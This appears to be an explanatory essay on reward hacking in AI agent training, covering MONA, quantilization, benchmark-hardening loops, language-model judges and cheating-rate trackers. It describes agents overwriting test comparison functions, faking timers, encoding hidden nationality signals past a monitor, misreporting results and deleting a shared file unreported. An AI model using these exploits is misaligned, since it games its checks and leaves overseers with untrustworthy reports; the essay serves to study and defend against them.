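|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
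| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training with the χ² penalty beat the trusted policy every time, while training on the proxy alone did worse than it every time. (For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and there is no difference between actions and visits because each response is a single action.) In the pandemic simulation, however, the penalty achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement, presumably because much better policies are very different from the trusted one.

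The figures also reflect whichever penalty strength worked best. Developers who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way, although the χ² penalty did well over a wider range of strengths. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make the more basic criticism that distance from an initial policy has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

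### Training each step on its own

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, limit how far ahead training makes the agent plan. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), targets multi-step exploits, which need at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. For example, an agent that has to write its own tests for the slicing feature could choose valid tests whose correct answer is always the empty string, then submit an interpreter that passes them by always returning the empty string.

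Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because the reward for passing also reinforces the earlier choice of easy tests. MONA cuts that connection. It trains each action *aᵢ* in state *sᵢ* only on its own immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

```
ordinary training:   r(sᵢ, aᵢ)  +  expected rewards from later steps
MONA:                r(sᵢ, aᵢ)  +  approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)
```

The approval is the overseer's forecast, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Using the causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval for that action, for instance by making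 a bad idea sound good.

They tested the method in three environments, giving ordinary training and MONA the same rewards in the first two. In one, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that passed them, so the measured score was high even though the programs did badly on good hidden tests. MONA's agent wrote better programs despite a lower measured score. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to behave like a bad programmer at the start to leave room for improvement.

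In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. The data were constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced the ordinarily trained agent's accuracy but not the MONA agent's, which was about as high as possible without using nationality.

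The third environment is a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera's view can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackaged the experiment and used the released data to confirm the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA for a neural-network agent. At the end of ordinary training, the agent used the exploit in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

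That result depended on a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with a learned one, the best run still showed no exploits, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training was also short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. This is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer can keep MONA safe, but it shows that we can't assume the overseer's approval will be good.

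### What approval lets through

MONA does not prevent an exploit that fits in one step. In the programming environment, the agent could still read its tests on the second turn and write a program that returns the ten expected outputs one by one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that single steps are easier to check. That depends on the size of a step. If it is one shell command, the overseer can perhaps see that the command overwrites a test file. If it is a thousand lines of code, the overseer must again judge a whole submission.

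Designers can also easily let the multi-step exploits back in. An obvious way to improve the approval is to base it on how well a fixed copy of the model finishes the task. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans, the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy made decisions by nationality. Basing approval on a prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. The approval has to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than whether it would earn a high reward.

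Even with proper approval, multi-step exploits remain possible because the first step may earn approval for an innocent reason. Suppose the overseer likes short, readable tests. The agent learns to write easy tests because they earn approval, without aiming to make the next step easier, and then finds that a trivial program passes them. Farquhar and colleagues say that such cases prevent them from straightforwardly proving that MONA rules out a class of exploits. They consider stumbling on an exploit much less dangerous than training that searches for one, which seems right, but memory safety rules out overflows however they arise.

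The drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. It can still do more than copy people, though. If the approval accurately estimates how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert.

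Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and patch. There is no public sign that any developer has trained a frontier model with MONA, quantilization or the χ² penalty. By contrast, *Correlated Proxies* describes the KL penalty as current practice in training on human feedback, and Laidlaw (2025) says it seems to work okay in a talk on the same work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*. Developers may do something different when they train agents against test suites.

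### A lower rate or none at all

In a memory-safe language, a write past the end of a block never succeeds. Quantilization only limits how often an exploit can happen. If the trusted policy commits an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may commit it once in 1,000. If developers then train a model on the selected attempts and quantilize it as the new trusted policy, the rate can rise tenfold again. By the fourth quantilization, the bound allows the exploit on every attempt.

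The bound rules out an action only if the trusted policy never takes it, since 1/*q* times zero is zero. There may be actions that a person would never take, but a language model typically assigns some probability to almost any sequence of tokens. Current models are also doubtful choices for the trusted policy, because the lowest cheating rate in the AISI tests was 7.8% of runs, counting failed attempts. With *q* = 0.1, the bound would allow cheating in up to 78% of runs.

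Whether a bound is good enough depends on the harm. A customer can tolerate an interpreter that is occasionally wrong about a slice if the agent usually does much better work than before, but good average performance can't be expected to reassure a company whose systems the agent breaks into.

On the first of the five tests, none of the three methods includes a description of what a task is for, so engineers could write the training code once for all tasks. The knowledge of the task comes from the trusted policy or the overseer instead. This may still be worthwhile, because people can demonstrate a task or recognise a sensible step even when they can't specify the result. But an overseer who approves the wrong step is still a weak check.

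The second test is whether a violation can be detected from a run. For language models, engineers can calculate how much more likely an output is under the new policy than under the trusted one, and reject the output if that ratio exceeds a fixed limit. This identifies unusual outputs, many of which will be harmless. With MONA, engineers can inspect the training code to confirm that later rewards don't reach earlier steps, but they can't tell from a finished run whether the agent coordinated its steps.

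All three methods can sacrifice a lot of legitimate work, as the pandemic simulation and Heath's learned overseer suggest. They differ in how well they resist an adaptive adversary. Taylor's bound holds even for the worst possible errors in the proxy, provided they are all overestimates, but repeated selection weakens it. MONA has been tested only in small experiments so far, and the loan agent got around one plausible way of giving approval.

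The bounds cover more kinds of exploit than anything else so far, since they apply equally to tampering, leaked answers and weak checks, but they only lower the rate of exploits. MONA covers fewer exploits. It should discourage an agent from first taking over something the grader trusts and later using it to fake a score, a common pattern in Zheng and colleagues' collection. But an agent that can run scripts could often do both in one command, and then MONA's protection depends on whether the overseer understands the script.

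## How far do repair and judgement get without a rule?

Isolation can't repair a test suite that never uses a start position, and limits on an agent's behaviour only make the agent less likely to exploit the gap. Even without a rule that covers every task, developers can still search for such gaps and repair them, have someone judge the finished work, or train agents that seldom cheat.

### Repair with and without a boundary

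Wang and colleagues attacked ten popular benchmarks with a system called BenchJack. It maps how a benchmark computes its scores, looks for flaws of eight known types, then builds an exploit and runs it. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to an agent in an ordinary evaluation. BenchJack found 219 flaws. Most affected either a single task or a whole benchmark, and the near-perfect scores came from the benchmark-wide flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit only had to submit a nine-line file that the test program loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass.

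A coding agent then patched the benchmarks. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle on those four. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were still exploitable, and BenchJack had no working exploit left against two of them, WebArena and OSWorld.

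The benchmarks that stayed secure had features such as strong isolation and a fixed format for results. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, no patch to the grader's code could separate them. Repair therefore seems to work best where part of the integrity condition already holds. The two zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because BenchJack both guided the patches and measured their success, and a different attacker might find exploits that it missed.

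### Hackers, fixers and solvers

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested their repairs against stronger attackers than the one used to develop them. Their method uses three language-model agents in turn. A hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task, a fixer edits the grader to reject the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that legitimate solutions still pass. The cycle then repeats with the edited grader. The hacker can read the grader's code, which an agent under evaluation normally can't, and fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

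One test case was KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The grader measured speed with an ordinary Python function, so a submission could replace that function with one that always returned zero and appear infinitely fast. Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, played both hacker and fixer. Before the repairs, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attacks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%. From the eighth round on, neither succeeded, even with hints from published exploits.

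However, the final grader also rejected every honest solution from both models. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked the function along with the exploits. After the fixer saw the rejected honest solutions and repaired the grader again, the grader accepted 98% of honest solutions from Gemini and 92% from Claude, without letting any attacks through.

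On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a model did play the solver, the loop reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 39% to 17%. The share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical program, and the fixer added tests that compared the program's calculations with a reference. These tests blocked a way of faking the result but also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different formula.

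A few tasks could not be repaired. One required the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the task's container, the result looks the same as if the agent had only deleted the file, so no change to the grader would let it distinguish overwriting from deletion.

### Fewer exploits, and different ones

In October 2026 an overlapping group, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, published a larger experiment in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first audited 1,860 tasks from five collections by instructing three leading models to pass without solving the tasks and without seeing the graders' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. The June paper gives 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%, but both papers report 3,632 cheating runs, so these are probably two counts of the same data. Both figures measure how many tasks those models could exploit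 when told to, not how often agents do so unprompted.

Many tasks could be exploited in more than one way. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display that supported three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names. Others started a dummy process that looked like the display, or replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. A patch against any one of these tricks would not stop the other two.

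Zeng, Zhong and colleagues therefore began by moving each grader into a separate environment, much as SplitBench does, and passing it only the files that the task was supposed to produce. A hacker and a fixer then worked on what remained, for up to 15 rounds. A repair had to get past a reviewer, accept a stored set of honest solutions, and allow a model with no knowledge of the grader to solve the task afresh. The hacker and fixer both ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks at several stages:

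| Stage | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks, grader's code hidden | Successful attacks, grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

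With the code hidden, separation alone more than halved the success rate, and the last ten rounds of repair lowered it by only one percentage point. With the code visible, repair helped more than separation, but the first two rounds lowered the rate by almost 10 points each and the last five by less than one point each. At the pace of those last five, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds.

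The last column, which roughly measures how much there is left to discover, matters even though an agent under evaluation usually can't read the grader. The code of many benchmarks is public. An agent in training also learns a little about its grader from every score, and over many thousands of attempts it can discover most of what it would have found in the code.

The same distinction explains the zeros on KernelBench in June, which came from attackers that couldn't see the repaired grader. When Zeng, Zhong and colleagues hardened 53 KernelBench tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate also fell to zero with the code hidden, but it still succeeded in 81% of attacks when it could see the code.

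Later rounds can find fewer exploits and still find new ones. Suppose a grader has one exploit that an attacker finds in half its attempts, and 100 others that it finds once in 1,000 attempts each. Repairing the common exploit reduces the attacker's success rate from about 55% to about 10%. After that, every round can find a new exploit, but each repair lowers the rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The KernelBench hacker behaved much like this. It was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, long after the outside attackers had stopped succeeding. One of its exploits slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, for an apparent speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers without access to the code did not find this exploit in 49 attempts on the same task.

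A low success rate for exploits is therefore more reassuring in a test than in training. An exploit that works once in 1,000 attempts hardly affects a test score, but in training it may be the one success that the algorithm reinforces.

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, a library for astronomers, and the hacker found several ways to pass the tests without fixing it. The hacker first submitted its own tests in place of the real ones. After a repair, it disabled the function that compares results with expected values. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker's code searched the running program for that function and overwrote it. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests, or ended the program early. By the end, Claude Opus 5 failed to exploit the task in all three of its attempts, even with the code visible.

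That is a success for repair, but most of those attacks were possible because the submitted code ran in the same program as the tests. SplitBench, which separates running the code from judging it, would probably have stopped most of them at once. By patching one exploit at a time, the fixer was in effect working out parts of the integrity condition.

### A benchmark where no exploit paid

The best evidence that graders can withstand exploits comes from *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very large programming projects, such as writing a C compiler or porting the cluster-management system Kubernetes to another language. Agents worked for up to ten hours on each project. A language model read the records of 1,300 runs and rated how suspicious each one was. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the grader. In 132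 runs, or about 10%, it submitted work that contained a deliberate bypass, but none of these submissions earned any reward.

Before Desai and colleagues accepted a task, an agent searched it for ways to cheat, and the task's author had to fix whatever the agent found. Six tasks ran without internet access. The hidden tests were unusually thorough, with 68,186 comparisons for one project. For four of the projects, a second model operated the finished application as a user would, and the final reward was the lower of the score it gave and the test score.

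If the 132 bypasses are typical, the true success rate is probably below about 2.2%. That estimate includes only exploits that somebody noticed. An exploit that fooled the grader and left no trace in the record would look like a genuine success, and Desai and colleagues say they don't know how many they missed. The difficulty of the projects may also have kept the rate low, since no agent completed more than 30% of them, and a trick that gets past a few tests achieves little when there are thousands.

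These agents also had no chance to learn from a bypass that earned nothing, because each run was a single evaluation. SWE-Marathon shows that careful preparation can defeat the exploits that agents in mid-2026 came up with unprompted, but it doesn't test whether the same graders would still work if they were used in training.

### What a model can judge

Several of these results already depend on judgement. When an attack in the table passed, a language model judged whether it had cheated or actually done the task.

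In the simplest arrangement, a program gives the judge the original request, a record of the agent's actions and the files it produced. The judge then answers a list of questions, such as whether the agent edited any tests or copied expected values, and cites evidence for each answer. For the slicing task, the judge could open the interpreter's code and find a table of 109 strings, or notice that the code never uses the start position. Nobody has to write a specification first, because the model learned in training how Python slices work and what people usually mean by such a request.

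This is why judges can catch weak checks when a general rule can't. They supply some of the missing information about what people want. But that information reflects what people usually want, so the customer with the unusual dialect would get the wrong verdict unless the request described the dialect.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where it was easy to copy expected outputs into a program or edit the test files. They looked for cheating with a language-model judge, extra tests that the agents never saw, and a check for edited files, and compared the results with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. The extra tests added very little, which is surprising given how many benchmarks rely on hidden tests.

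One possible reason is that a table of copied answers is obvious to anyone who reads the code. A program that handles most inputs and quietly gets the rest wrong is harder to classify, because honest programmers write such programs too. Judges also do much worse on some collections of runs, such as BenchShield's, where one judge did worse than guessing.

The agent's reasoning can help or mislead a judge. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Kunvar Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. These rationales often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, and a judge may believe them.

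People can make the same mistake. When peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2, an automated grader marked some runs as cheating. peralice skimmed them and suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded innocent. A closer look showed that the model had reported numbers that differed from the ones in its code, and that the difference mattered. A judge that read only the account would have cleared those runs, so a judge has to compare the account with the code.

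### When the agent trains against its judge

Judges face a harder test when their verdicts are used as the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes several attempts to use verdicts this way. One judge scored web pages by comparing their source code and screenshots with a checklist. Models trained on its scores learned to write increasingly long code, because the judge scored longer code higher. The team then built a judge that plans a series of clicks and other inputs, carries them out in a real browser, and scores what happens. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the pages scored better on held-out tasks.

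An agent trained on Gaia2, Meta's set of tasks for AI assistants, learned to produce outputs so complicated that the model judging them approved work it should have rejected. Isolation can't prevent this because the judge has to read what the agent produced. The recruiter whose model reads CVs with hidden instructions has the same problem.

Judges also make mistakes that no agent has encouraged. The Qwen team asked models to assess whole software projects and compared their scores with the results of existing tests. Some judges read the code without running it. Others ran only the tests that came with the project, excused its failures, or repaired the code before scoring it. With better instructions, a judge picked the best of up to four projects 67% of the time, up from 58%, but still more detailed instructions lowered that to 60%. The best judge the team tried, Claude Opus 4.7, picked correctly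 70% of the time.

That is accurate enough to be useful for selecting training data. A model trained on 9,139 projects that a judge approved scored 23.5 on a later test, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen projects. But a model trained on all 19,050 projects, good and bad, scored 24.8. A judge with this error rate is useful when good examples are scarce, but it is far from a guarantee.

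### Agents that seldom cheat

If agents rarely tried to cheat, imperfect graders and judges would matter less. The reward-hacking test in Gray Swan's tracker measures how close current models are to that. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with its scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

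| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's page gives the figures for the GPT models and Gemini 4 Neon. The other figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

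The range is very wide, so developers can evidently do a lot about cheating without a property that rules out the whole class. The difference matters to anyone choosing between these models for ordinary work. But a low average rate over particular situations doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat in any one of them. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. If it cheated in only a fifth of that scenario's runs, it would score 0.8%.

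Results can also differ a lot between scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are tied in Gray Swan's test, but on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. Fable's 10% came almost entirely from two environments.

Telling agents not to cheat has similarly uneven effects. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four models cheated more after a warning. As with repair, there were fewer exploits and the remaining ones were different, shifting from searching the web to probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

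Training also involves so many attempts that a cheating rate of 0.8% still means thousands of attempts with cheating. As with two proof checkers, the failures of the agent and the grader aren't independent, because training reinforces the attempts in which the agent tries an exploit and the grader misses it. The share of runs that succeed by cheating could therefore be higher than the roughly one in 1,000 obtained by multiplying 0.8% by the 12% of exploits that a repaired grader might miss.

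A low rate also doesn't show why the agent behaves well. It might care about the task, or it might expect the grader to punish cheating. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues found a way to separate these motives. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

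A model like that could do very well on a cheating test as long as it believed the grader disapproved of cheating, but it would behave differently once it believed otherwise. The experiment used one older model without safety training, so it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has this motive. It does show that reinforcement learning can make a model pay more attention to what the grader wants, and a test that only counts instances of cheating can't distinguish that attention from honesty.

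Removing exploits from training tasks could also make the resulting agents more trustworthy, even where their graders are still weak. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### Do graders have to keep changing?

The Qwen team concludes from experiences like these that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". This is the argument from missing information about what people want, with the added practical conclusion that developers must keep rebuilding the grader as the agent improves.

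The team's strongest evidence comes from training on software repositories. They had already removed later fixes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. With these measures in place, agents that searched the history or tampered with tests succeeded less often than average. But the 4% of runs in which the agent retrieved the solution from elsewhere succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team then added a monitor that penalised suspicious actions, such as looking up the original fix. Periodically, another agent read recent runs and added any new tricks to the monitor's list.

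Without the monitor, 28.6% of attempts passed by cheating and 40.2% passed cleanly, averaged across three benchmarks. With it, 0.6% passed by cheating and 60.5% passed cleanly. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, but the rate of clean passes rose by half. The weakness is that the same monitor was used to measure the results, so if the agent learned a trick that wasn't on the list, those runs would count as clean.

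There is a good case against the team's conclusion, at least in its general form. The team cites the theorem that interesting properties of programs are undecidable, and the work of Skalse and colleagues on hackable rewards. But engineers enforced memory safety despite the same undecidability, and a hackable reward need not have any exploits. Some graders can also keep the same standard of correctness as agents get stronger. A stronger agent may expose bugs in a program that checks proofs of a given theorem, but the rules of logic still determine what each repair should achieve, and the bugs may eventually run out.

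Separating the grading from the model also appears to keep working as attackers get stronger. On the KernelBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 85.5% of its attacks on the original graders, even with the graders' code hidden. After Zeng, Zhong and colleagues moved the grading and timing out of its reach, none of its attacks succeeded, even before the first round of repair.

Constantly changing a grader also causes problems. Each new version can start rejecting honest work, as the final KernelBench grader did in June, so someone has to check every version for this. Evaluators also need a test that stays the same if they want to compare this year's models with last year's.

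The team's view is more convincing for work that nobody can specify in advance, such as a web page or a whole application. The team also studied 125,528 conversations between professional programmers and a coding assistant. After the initial requests, 20% of the programmers' messages expressed dissatisfaction and 3.5% expressed approval. Most of the rest made the next request. About a fifth of the complaints were that the assistant had misunderstood what the programmer wanted. A grader written before such a conversation can't account for what the programmer says later, so it would need updating even if the agent never improved.
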